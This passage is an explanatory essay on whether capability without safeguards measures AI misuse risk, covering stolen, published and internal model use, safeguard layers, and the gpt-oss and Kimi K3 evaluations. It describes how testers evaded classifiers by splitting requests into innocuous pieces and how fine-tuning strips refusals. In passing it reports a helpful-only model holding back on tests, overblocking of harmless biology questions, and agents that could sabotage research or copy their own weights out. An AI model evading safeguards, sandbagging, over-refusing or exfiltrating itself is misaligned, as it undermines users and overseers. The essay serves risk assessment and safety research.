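# Stolen, released and internal AI models: is capability without safeguards the right measure of risk?

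## What stands between a model's abilities and the person using it?

A large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a vast amount of text and develops abilities that its developer did not individually choose. Some of these abilities can be used to cause harm. A model that helps an engineer repair a security flaw can often help an attacker exploit it, and the biology used to make vaccines overlaps with the biology used to make weapons. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures to reduce harmful use, such as training the model to refuse requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring user accounts.

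Most people only use a model with its safeguards on. A thief who copied the model, a stranger who downloaded a published one, or an employee of the developer might use it without them. Some people therefore argue that anyone judging a model's risk should look at what it can do with the safeguards off. Whether that is right depends a good deal on where each safeguard is, because some are copied with the model and others remain on the developer's computers.

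### Using a model and having a copy of it

The part of a model worth stealing is its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion of them. At one byte each, they take up 405 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

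A lone teenager would struggle to pay for the computing power to run a large model, but a company or a government could easily afford it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $200,000. Running it at its original numerical precision takes at least $300,000 worth of processors. The estimate for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model whose weights are also public, is $256,000. These figures are in early 2025 prices and exclude servers and electricity. Renting the machines is often easier than buying them.

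Nearly everyone else uses a model through an API (application programming interface). The user's program sends text to the developer's servers, which run the model and return only the answer. For present purposes, a chat website works the same way. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) divides access into seven levels, from models that nobody outside the company can access to models whose every component anyone can download. The most important point on that scale is where a copy leaves the developer's servers. Until then, the developer can filter requests, limit how many a user sends, keep logs and cut users off. Once a copy is out, a capable user can remove safety features unobserved, and a developer who has released everything cannot take it back.

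### Where the safeguards sit

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most advanced models, sorts their protective measures into five classes: capability limitation, behavioural alignment, detection and intervention, access control, and support for defences in the wider world.

Capability limitation aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights. Developers can filter the training data so that the model never reads detailed accounts of weapons development, for example. But much of the same science has legitimate uses, and a model may still piece dangerous knowledge together from harmless sources. Unlearning tries to remove specific knowledge afterwards, for example by training the model further on material that overwrites it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a modest amount of retraining may bring the knowledge back, and that a user can get around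 either method by supplying the missing facts in the prompt.

Behavioural alignment also changes the weights, but it leaves the model's knowledge intact. The most relevant part here is refusal training, in which developers show the model dangerous requests with refusals as the correct answers, and reward it for responses that human or automated raters prefer. Because the model keeps its abilities, malicious fine-tuning (further training to remove refusals or raise dangerous abilities) is a serious worry once somebody has the weights.

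Developers put systems around the model to detect dangerous use and intervene. The main tool is the classifier, a separate program that scans prompts or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Some classifiers are themselves language models. Probes, a kind that takes less compute, read the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. When a classifier flags something, the developer can block the response, end the session, have a person review the conversation or, in severe cases, call the police.

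Access control sets rules about who may use what. It includes identity checks, looser safeguards for vetted users, and staged access, which means giving a model or its most dangerous functions to a few people before others. The Forum also counts limits on the model itself as access control. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser) may have to work in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with little or no network access.

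A developer can support outside defences without changing the model. It might fund better screening by the companies that make DNA to order, or give tools to the people who defend power grids.

### One request, start to finish

A customer with an ordinary account might ask Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, to write a working attack on a known flaw in a web browser. The account determines which safeguards apply. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a probe screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cyberattacks to a trained classifier, which determines whether to block it, based partly on the probe's result. If the classifier blocks the request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

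Safeguards can block harmless requests along with dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost every biology question blocked, including harmless ones. It accepted that this would annoy users because it feared missing a dangerous question. An update in August cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests.

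If the customer disguises the request and the classifier misses it, the model may still decline because of its refusal training. If it starts to answer, another classifier can check the answer as it appears. In an October 2024 plan posted with its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described one that updates its score with each new fragment of text. If the developer filtered the training data, the effect would show only at this point, as missing information in the answer.

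Developers can also run checks after the model has answered. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes a second set of classifiers that review conversations afterwards. These can be slower and more powerful because no customer is waiting. The company says it can often adjust its classifiers to fix a newly found weakness in one to ten days. A developer can also shut the user's account.

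A patient attacker will try to avoid setting off any of these alarms. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working attack from the model alone. It did report 11 possible breaks, and in 10 of them the testers had split the task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational and were allowed under Anthropic's policy.

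Most of these safeguards are absent when someone runs a copy of the weights on machines the developer doesn't control. The developer has no account to close and receives no logs, and no classifier screens the prompts unless the holder installs one. The only remaining safeguards are those that training put into the weights, which the holder can change.

### What travels with the model

An access channel is a way for a person or an agent to run a model. Four matter here: the public service, stolen weights, published weights, and internal use, meaning any use by the developer, its contractors or its own agents, before or after release. The table gives the normal case for each.

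| Safeguard | Public service | Stolen weights | Published weights | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Survives | Survives until the holder adds the knowledge | Survives until a user adds the knowledge | Survives |
| Unlearning | Survives | Can be removed | Can be removed | Survives, except in versions made before it |
| Refusal training | Survives, though clever prompts may get past it | Can be removed | Can be removed | Survives in the released version; absent from some test versions |
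| Classifiers and probes | Present; relaxed for some vetted users | Never present | Never present, unless the host adds them | Can be switched off or weakened |
| Monitoring by the developer | Present | Never present | Never present | Depends on the developer |
| Identity checks and account bans | Present | Never present | Never present, or a single check at download | Staff permissions take their place |
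| Sandboxes and tool permissions | Present where the developer runs the tools | Never present, unless the thief wants them | The user's choice | Present, but can be loosened |
| Outside defences, such as DNA screening | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive |

Theft and publication look almost alike in the table, but they can put different versions of a model into circulation. A developer that publishes a model chooses the version, and may filter its training data more heavily because the weights will be public. A thief takes whatever is on the servers, which may include versions from partway through training that were never trained to refuse requests, so the thief would have no refusal training to remove.

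Internal use is the least settled case, because what stands between the model's abilities and the user depends almost entirely on how a particular team has set up a particular run. A safeguard can exist and still be missing from a run that goes wrong. In its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it was building controls to keep its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intended.

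The table has no row for security against theft of the weights, because that security acts earlier, by determining how likely it is that the column for stolen weights ever applies. Anthropic made the same distinction in May 2025, when it listed its safeguards against misuse of Claude Opus 4 separately from its security against theft. RAND, a research organisation, grades security against theft from SL1 to SL5.

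### Two tests that measure different things

Unmitigated capability is what a model can do for a determined user when no safeguard refuses, blocks or monitors the use. Developers can't determine it by inspecting the weights, so they estimate it by experiment, often with a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse dangerous ones. Testing the public service with its safeguards in place is a different experiment and can give very different results.

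Fable 5.1 shows how much a model's abilities can differ from what its users can get from it. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights but looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic describes these as "more permissive safeguards" in one place and says in another that Mythos has none, so readers have to check the setting for each result. For the cyber tests, it states that the safeguards were off. In one of those tests, Mythos produced working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser's code in 245 of 250 attempts, with some of the browser's usual defences removed. Anthropic published no cyber scores for Fable. Fable's classifiers fired consistently across all the cyber tests, which made its performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8, the model that answers in its place. Running Fable on those tasks would therefore mostly measure Opus 4.8, along with some of the classifiers' behaviour,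 and would show almost nothing about what the model could do if it were stolen.

A refusal similarly doesn't show whether a model is unwilling or unable to do a task. In July 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused. The helpful-only version tried and fell well short, which showed that the model lacked the ability.

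Testing the guarded service measures how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. Anthropic held a public challenge with an earlier set of classifiers, in which people tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Each of the four spent an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. Their answers scored slightly higher for detail than a helpful-only model's on the second question, but lower on the other seven (6.0 against 9.6 on the sixth, for instance). The gap probably overstates how much detail is lost by evading the classifiers, because participants tended to move on as soon as they had a passing score.

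Results like these describe the service as it was on the day of the test. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August, the service began answering questions it had refused the week before, without any change to the model's abilities.

Helpful-only models are also imperfect tools for measuring capability. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, though the company doubts that this altered its conclusions. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a forum post, reports that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 held back on tests much more often than the ordinary version when its instructions gave it a goal that conflicted with accuracy. The other helpful-only models in that comparison did not hold back more than their ordinary counterparts. A helpful-only model also keeps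 any gaps in knowledge left by filtering its training data, and a determined attacker could try to fill them. Its score is therefore only an estimate of unmitigated capability and is quite possibly too low.

Residual risk is the risk judged to remain with safeguards in place. The Frontier Model Forum describes how some developers have begun to estimate it. They start with the risk without safeguards and estimate how far the safeguards reduce it, using data on how much effort the safeguards take to defeat and expert guesses about who would attack and how long they would persist. Then they vary the assumptions to see which ones most affect the result.

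A model can be rated high on capability and low on remaining risk. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. It still judges the remaining risk of catastrophe from this to be low, though not negligible, because of its classifiers, vetting of exempt users, bounties for reporting vulnerabilities, rapid-response plans, and security against theft. The capability finding still applies when someone already has a copy of the weights, but none of these measures would prevent them from using that capability.

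## Why would capability without safeguards be the measure of risk?

METR is a research organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Its paper *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing a powerful model just before release is too late, because the developer can put outsiders at risk by using the model privately, or just by having it. Testing just before the sale is early enough for products like cars, drugs and toys when the danger is mainly to the customer.

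The essay names three dangers that arise before release. Somebody could steal the model and use it to do harm. Employees could misuse it for ideological or practical reasons. AI agents could also pursue unintended goals, perhaps even during training, for instance by sabotaging research or copying their own weights to computers outside the company. Testing a model just before its public launch does little about theft and comes too late to prevent harm from earlier internal use. METR still considers such tests probably necessary, since customers can misuse a public service too. But it wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, and to secure their weights before they develop more powerful models.

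According to one of the essay's footnotes, a developer can end the risk from outside users by withdrawing a model from its public service, and the risk from internal use by no longer using it internally. Stopping training doesn't end the risk of theft, because the weights can be stolen for as long as a copy exists.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) separated "deployment risks", which come from using a model, from "containment risks", which come from merely possessing one. Under the policy, a model reached the third level of danger if it could do certain harmful things immediately, or after improvements costing less than 1% as much as the original training. Those improvements included further training, which a thief can do at will but a customer can't.

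### The argument in steps

Neither METR nor Anthropic concluded from this that capability is the measure of risk. Getting there takes a few more steps:

1. A model's dangerous abilities are in its weights, and most safeguards leave them there.
2. Some people or agents will run the model through channels where the safeguards are absent or easy to remove.
3. Safeguards on the public service don't reduce the harm done through those other channels.
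4. In those channels, the harm depends on the model's unmitigated capability.
5. Anyone judging the model's risk should therefore measure its unmitigated capability, whatever the public service refuses to do.

Few people would dispute steps 1 and 3. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats security against theft as protection for all the other safeguards.

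Step 2 is a prediction, and its reliability depends on the channel. It is certain for published weights and much less certain for theft. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B reportedly leaked before Meta published it. But Meta was about to give the weights away, so the leak may be weak evidence about models that a company means to keep private.

Step 4 is weaker than it looks, and most of the serious objections start there. What a model can do for a determined user depends on the user as well as the model, and whether any such user exists also depends on more than the model.

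The argument has become more pressing as models have improved. According to the AI Lab Watch blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a developer can show that a system is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous abilities or that it is safe despite having them. AI companies relied on the first argument until 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous abilities in biology. A model that can't help with a weapon is harmless in that respect whoever holds it, but once it might help, its safety depends on its safeguards and on keeping the weights away from people who would remove those safeguards.

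### A simple formula

A little arithmetic shows how much the other channels could matter:

total risk = U × Σ w(1 − s)

U is the expected harm in a year if everyone who can reach the public service could use the model without safeguards. Σ sums the rest over the access channels. For each channel, w is its exposure as a fraction of that through an open public service, and s is the share of the harm that its safeguards prevent. So w(1 − s) is the fraction of U that occurs through that channel.

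All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Channel | w | s | Risk | Risk if the service's s rises to 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1U | 0.001U |
| Theft | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03U | 0.03U |
| Internal use | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02U | 0.02U |
| Total | | | 0.15U | 0.051U |

The 0.03 for theft could stand for a 3% chance that someone steals the weights and everybody ends up with a copy, or for a 30% chance that a thief keeps them private and does a tenth of the harm that would follow if everybody had them.

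In the last column, the developer's public safeguards let through 0.1% of the harm instead of 10%. This hundredfold improvement removes only about two thirds of the total risk, and even perfect safeguards on the service would leave 0.05U. Theft and internal use account for a third of the risk before the improvement and 98% afterwards, so the developer should probably work on those next. Cutting the exposure to theft from 0.03 to 0.01 would lower the total by 13% before the improvement and by 39% after it.

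This result depends heavily on the invented exposures. If theft and internal use together had a w of 0.0005, the same improvement to the service would remove more than 98% of the risk, and there would be little reason to worry about the other channels. The formula can't show which case is closer to the truth. That requires estimates of how likely theft is and how developers use their models internally.

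With w = 1 and s = 0, publishing the weights adds U to the total, raising it from 0.15U to 1.15U. Improving the service's safeguards then removes less than a tenth of the risk. Even that overstates the benefit, because the formula now counts some attackers twice. Someone who can download the model has little reason to try to get past the service's safeguards, so the true total is probably close to U. Open release is also irreversible, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasises, so the developer can't later bring the total back to 0.15U.

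### What the formula leaves out

The biggest simplification is treating U as the same for every channel, when it depends on who has the model and what else they have. A state that steals the weights may already have skilled hackers and good laboratories. The model might then add less to what the state could do, or it might add more because the state can use the help better, and it isn't obvious which.

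*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the effect of AI on nine types of cyberattack. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of them, but it didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. These estimates are tentative, apply to the AI systems of the time and cover only cyberattacks. Still, they are a reason not to assume that U is the same for a teenager, a criminal gang and an intelligence service.

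The same weights can be more useful in one place than another. A developer may run the model on much faster hardware, or surround it with scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and keeps it working through a long task. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that an attacker with an uncensored copy of the exact weights might therefore gain from using the developer's service. This makes a stolen copy less dangerous than the same model on the developer's servers with its safeguards off. But the thief can train the copy further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers who publish weights to consider a range of altered versions and to test the worst that malicious fine-tuning could produce. For a stolen or published model, U may therefore be higher than a test of the developer's own helpful-only version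 suggests.

Treating s as a single number is also crude, because safeguards that stop a casual user may only delay a patient one. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, give a more careful model of the public service. They consider novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice's chance of success rises with the time he puts in, and safeguards make him put in more time for the same chance. In symbols:

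p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests the novice gets answered, Q is the number he could make per hour without safeguards, and E(r) is the time he spends evading safeguards. The two p's are his chances of success with safeguards (post) and without them (pre). As an invented example, suppose he needs 400 answers and can make four requests an hour. Without safeguards, that takes 100 hours. If evading safeguards adds 150 hours, he needs 250 hours to have the same chance of success.

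How much harm this prevents depends on how many people would give up before 250 hours. Clymer and colleagues ask experts to estimate how long people would keep trying, how many attempts they would make each year, and how much damage a successful attempt would do. They then subtract the harm that would happen if nobody had the AI. U in the simple formula should also leave out that harm, because the model doesn't cause it.

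Their safety case claims, among other things, that the safeguards will stay in place, because nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. Theft of the weights would make that false. For someone who has a stolen copy with the refusals trained away, E(r) is roughly zero, so the 250 hours go back to 100. In one of their simulations, somebody discovers a trick that defeats all the safeguards on the service, and the risk takes three months to rise above the acceptable limit, which gives the developer time to fix the problem or restrict access. The three-month figure comes from example settings and isn't a forecast, but the developer couldn't restrict access to a stolen copy however long it had.

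Setting s to zero for the other channels in the invented example errs in the opposite direction, by somewhat overstating how unguarded they are. Some people who download a model won't know how to remove its refusals, or won't bother. In the theoretical model of *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), removable safeguards can still deter opportunistic users, though they may also hinder people using the model for defence. Internal use usually has some controls, even if only permissions and logs.

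The channels also affect one another. A competent thief may sell or publish the weights, or store them so badly that someone else steals them, a possibility that the AI Lab Watch post accuses companies of avoiding. If that happens, theft turns into open release and w jumps towards 1, so an estimate of w for theft has to include what the thief does with the weights.

### Is capability the same thing as risk?

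The claim that unmitigated capability is the right measure of risk has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that unmitigated capability is the risk, so safeguards on the public service hardly count. The weak form is that unmitigated capability determines the harm wherever safeguards are absent. An assessor who accepts the weak form needs to know the model's unmitigated capability, how likely each channel is (theft, release or internal use), and what protects each one.

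In the formula, the strong form means that the total is always U. In the invented example, this would overstate the risk nearly sevenfold, and about twentyfold once the developer has improved its safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) provides a real comparison between two older OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o. Both correctly answered about 70 to 75% of a set of questions on potentially dangerous chemistry. When the researchers turned the questions into requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so the scores on the original questions only approximate unmitigated capability. But they suggest that the models were about equally knowledgeable. Anyone who judged only their knowledge would have missed a large difference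 in how often they complied with dangerous requests, though much of that difference would disappear if someone stole both models.

A deeper problem with the strong form is that U is an amount of expected harm, which no test of a model measures directly. A test can show that a model gives correct advice about growing a virus, but estimating expected harm also requires knowing whether anybody wants to use that advice for a weapon and could carry it out. Capability creates risk only when someone has access, a motive and the means. The formula accounts for access through w, but it includes motive and means in U without showing them separately.

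Narayanan and Kapoor object in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that would-be bioterrorists can already find information about making pathogens on the internet. The hard parts are getting the materials, keeping the cells alive in a laboratory without becoming infected, and spreading the result. They make a related point about phishing (emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or file). A phishing email can look just like an ordinary one, and the malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model isn't given. We therefore learn very little about how much fraud a model will cause by testing whether it can write persuasive emails.

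Risk assessment researchers say much the same. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, because risk also depends on how many malicious people there are, how competent and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. They say developers tend to ask whether a model could cause a catastrophe but neglect how likely it is to do so, which can lead to needlessly strict limits. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, call capabilities "only the source of risk". They estimate risk from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. If any of these is zero, that kind of attack does no harm, however capable the model is.

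METR's later work also fits the objection. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission, and capability supplies only some of that.

All this is enough to reject the strong form as a general rule. But the objection works best if access, motive and means stay the same as models improve, and means clearly change, because a good enough model supplies some of the skill that an attacker lacks. The estimates for the nine types of cyberattack suggest that AI contributes to all four quantities that Murray and colleagues multiply, including the number of attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor granted in 2024 that AI might help with the laboratory work. In its precautionary rating of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assumes that the model gives significant help even to people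 with basic technical training. Such people still need materials and a reason to kill, but that few of them have succeeded so far is weaker evidence about what they could do with a much better assistant.

The weak form still holds despite the objection, and its critics nearly accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor say any model can be misused, so they want testers to stop asking whether it can and find out what attackers could do with the best models, to give defenders early warning. That is close to measuring unmitigated capability. Koessler and colleagues would prefer to set limits in terms of risk, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base much on. For now, they recommend that companies use these estimates to help choose capability limits, then rely mainly on those limits.

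Capability tests are also more informative when the result is low. If a model can't help a determined user do serious harm, then U is small whether the model is on a guarded service, on a thief's computer or free for anyone to download, so nobody needs to estimate the chance of theft. The test does have to get the most out of the model, which is why many companies' safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, include an intention not to underestimate what a model can do. A high result leaves the total risk uncertain. The same dangerous model could pose a total risk of 0.05U if its developer guards it well and close to U if its developer publishes it, and more capability tests wouldn't show which.

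## What remains of the safeguards when weights are published?

A model's capability without safeguards comes closest to measuring its risk when its weights are published. Anyone can get a copy, and the developer's monitoring and account bans don't apply to it. Some developers publish classifiers alongside their models, but anyone who runs a private copy can leave them off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives Qwen3Guard as an example of such a classifier.

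Refusal training comes with the downloaded weights, but it offers little protection. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that people who have the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Thinking Machines, a company that publishes its own models, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusals can't count as a durable safeguard for an open model.

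Withdrawing a model doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The official version was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate widely.

Developers of open models have often estimated the danger by measuring how frequently the released version refuses unsafe requests, but a determined attacker is least likely to use that version.

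### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tested what an attacker could do with the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker couldn't have built a model as good as gpt-oss, but could train it a good deal further. Few attackers have all of these resources, but the researchers wanted to find the worst case, so they used OpenAI's own best training methods.

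Researchers first trained the model further to remove its refusals. It then refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. An attacker could therefore remove the refusals without noticeably reducing the model's general ability.

The researchers then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold. For biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The biology tests used a helpful-only version of o3. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

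| Biology test | What it measures | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
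| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an experiment failed, using instructions that aren't online | Worse | Clearly better |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the Gryphon questions because it refused to answer. The retrained version beat the human experts, who scored about 20%. But the model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, even after extra training aimed at that weakness.

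SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. These results are less reassuring than the first set, because if o3 was only a little below the threshold, the retrained model may have been too.

Extra training helped less on the hacking tests. These included capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a prepared system and find hidden text. The training seemed to raise the score slightly on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. On five simulated networks, all the models failed completely unless the researchers gave them hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional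 challenges. An attacker searching through software on their own computers might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

The original gpt-oss had never refused any of these hacking tasks, so removing refusals made no difference there. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Developers want to fix these faults for customers doing harmless work, so later models were likely to score higher.

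Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability already available in open models but didn't substantially advance it. OpenAI says this finding contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The researchers say they may have missed the true worst case because their specialised training data was limited, they gave the model only simple tools, and they didn't try restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

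### The rivals that nobody retrained

For the comparison, OpenAI retrained its own model but didn't retrain the other open models or give them the same tools. The researchers acknowledge that this underestimates what the other models could do in the worst case.

Comparing a retrained gpt-oss with rivals that were not retrained makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them. As an invented example, suppose retrained gpt-oss scores 60 on a test and a rival scores 55 without retraining. Publishing gpt-oss then appears to add 5 points to what attackers can get. If the same training would raise the rival to 58, gpt-oss adds only 2 points, and if it would raise the rival to 65, gpt-oss adds nothing. OpenAI's main conclusion, that the release added little, is somewhat more secure because the comparison overstates what gpt-oss adds.

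The study measured the worst case for only one of the four open models, so it doesn't show how dangerous the other three already were. Perplexity Deep Research, a research service apparently built on DeepSeek R1, gave the researchers a rough idea of how much browsing might help an open model, but it wasn't the same experiment.

Thinking Machines later ran a test of this kind on its Inkling models. It fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, and says they gave no more help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than existing open models did. Again, how reassuring this is depends on how much people know about the existing models.

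### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is a much more capable open model than gpt-oss. The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched it on 16 July 2026. Moonshot later published the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) or carry out offensive cyber operations during the evaluations. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* claimed something slightly broader, that the model helped with both "without pushback". The evaluations covered only hacking, so they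 don't show what K3 does when someone asks about a biological weapon.

Other evidence shows that K3 does have some refusal training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a competing family of open models, found that K3 refused 96% of requests on a safety test designed for the United Arab Emirates and scored 0.975 out of 1 for safety over long conversations. K3 probably refuses many harmful chat requests but didn't treat the institutes' hacking tasks as something to refuse. An attacker with similar tasks would not need to train away any refusals.

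AISI had found much the same with the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but this barely hindered the testing.

K3 was well behind the leading US models. One of the institutes' tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and about 76% for the leading US models. The leading models were able to run any code they liked, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading models.

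K3 completed the network attack once in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI took this to mean that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the attack was much easier than breaking into a well-run bank would be.

The institutes tested the closed US models with their safeguards off. That is the right way to compare the models' abilities, but it doesn't compare what a criminal could get from them. Anyone with enough computing power can get K3's full 32%. Most people trying to get the closed models' 76% would face classifiers, and some would never get past them. K3 could easily be more useful to those people despite being weaker, so its lag behind the leaders is only partly reassuring.

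### What does one more open model add?

Defenders of open release often reply that a developer should answer only for marginal risk, the risk its model adds beyond that of tools already available. If criminals can already download a model that is just as good at hacking, another one gives them very little, and they can still use the first if the developer decides not to publish.

This is a serious objection to treating capability as risk, even for published weights. In the earlier formula, U is the harm from unguarded public access, excluding harm that people would do anyway with another model. A very capable model can therefore have a U close to zero if an equally good one is already freely available.

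In its July 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, considered the risks and benefits that open weights add beyond those of closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed. The finding was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it did not cover later ones.

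Openness also has benefits. AISI points out that users can run an open model privately, without sending their data to its developer, and can rely on it not to change or disappear. AISI uses such models in some of its safety research. Thinking Machines argues that publishing models keeps expertise from concentrating in a few companies. It also says open weights showed researchers how shallow refusal training is.

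Published weights also help defenders. The winners of a US government contest in AI cybersecurity fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes the more general argument that many independent researchers can work together to audit a model and find vulnerabilities.

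Publishing weights might have an even bigger benefit, which is reducing the risk that future AI systems escape human control and kill most or all people. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, a forum post mainly about this risk, argues that open models reduce it by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of AI, and that effects on this risk could easily outweigh everything else. If that is right, even a release that causes some deaths could be worthwhile. But the argument is very hard to check, and a developer who wants to publish has an obvious reason to believe it.

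Having the weights also isn't enough to use a model well. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* says that assessing an open model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos requires looking at its scaffolding and the computing power to run it, as well as its weights. Scaffolding and computing power cost money, but perhaps not enough to deter many criminals. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the prices their developers advertised. Running a huge model privately would cost more, though an attacker still wouldn't need to be rich, and renting it from a company leaves records.

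An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that freely available models are already extremely useful for various offensive cyber tasks. If so, withholding another model of the same quality mainly deprives honest users. But releasing it also brings less benefit, because defenders and researchers can already download an equally good one. A developer who counts only the harm a release adds beyond existing models has to count its benefits the same way.

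### Small steps and first steps

The trouble with looking at one release at a time is that the small additions accumulate. Suppose every developer considers it acceptable to raise the total risk from open models by up to 2%. Starting from a risk of R, the total after n releases could reach:

R × 1.02ⁿ

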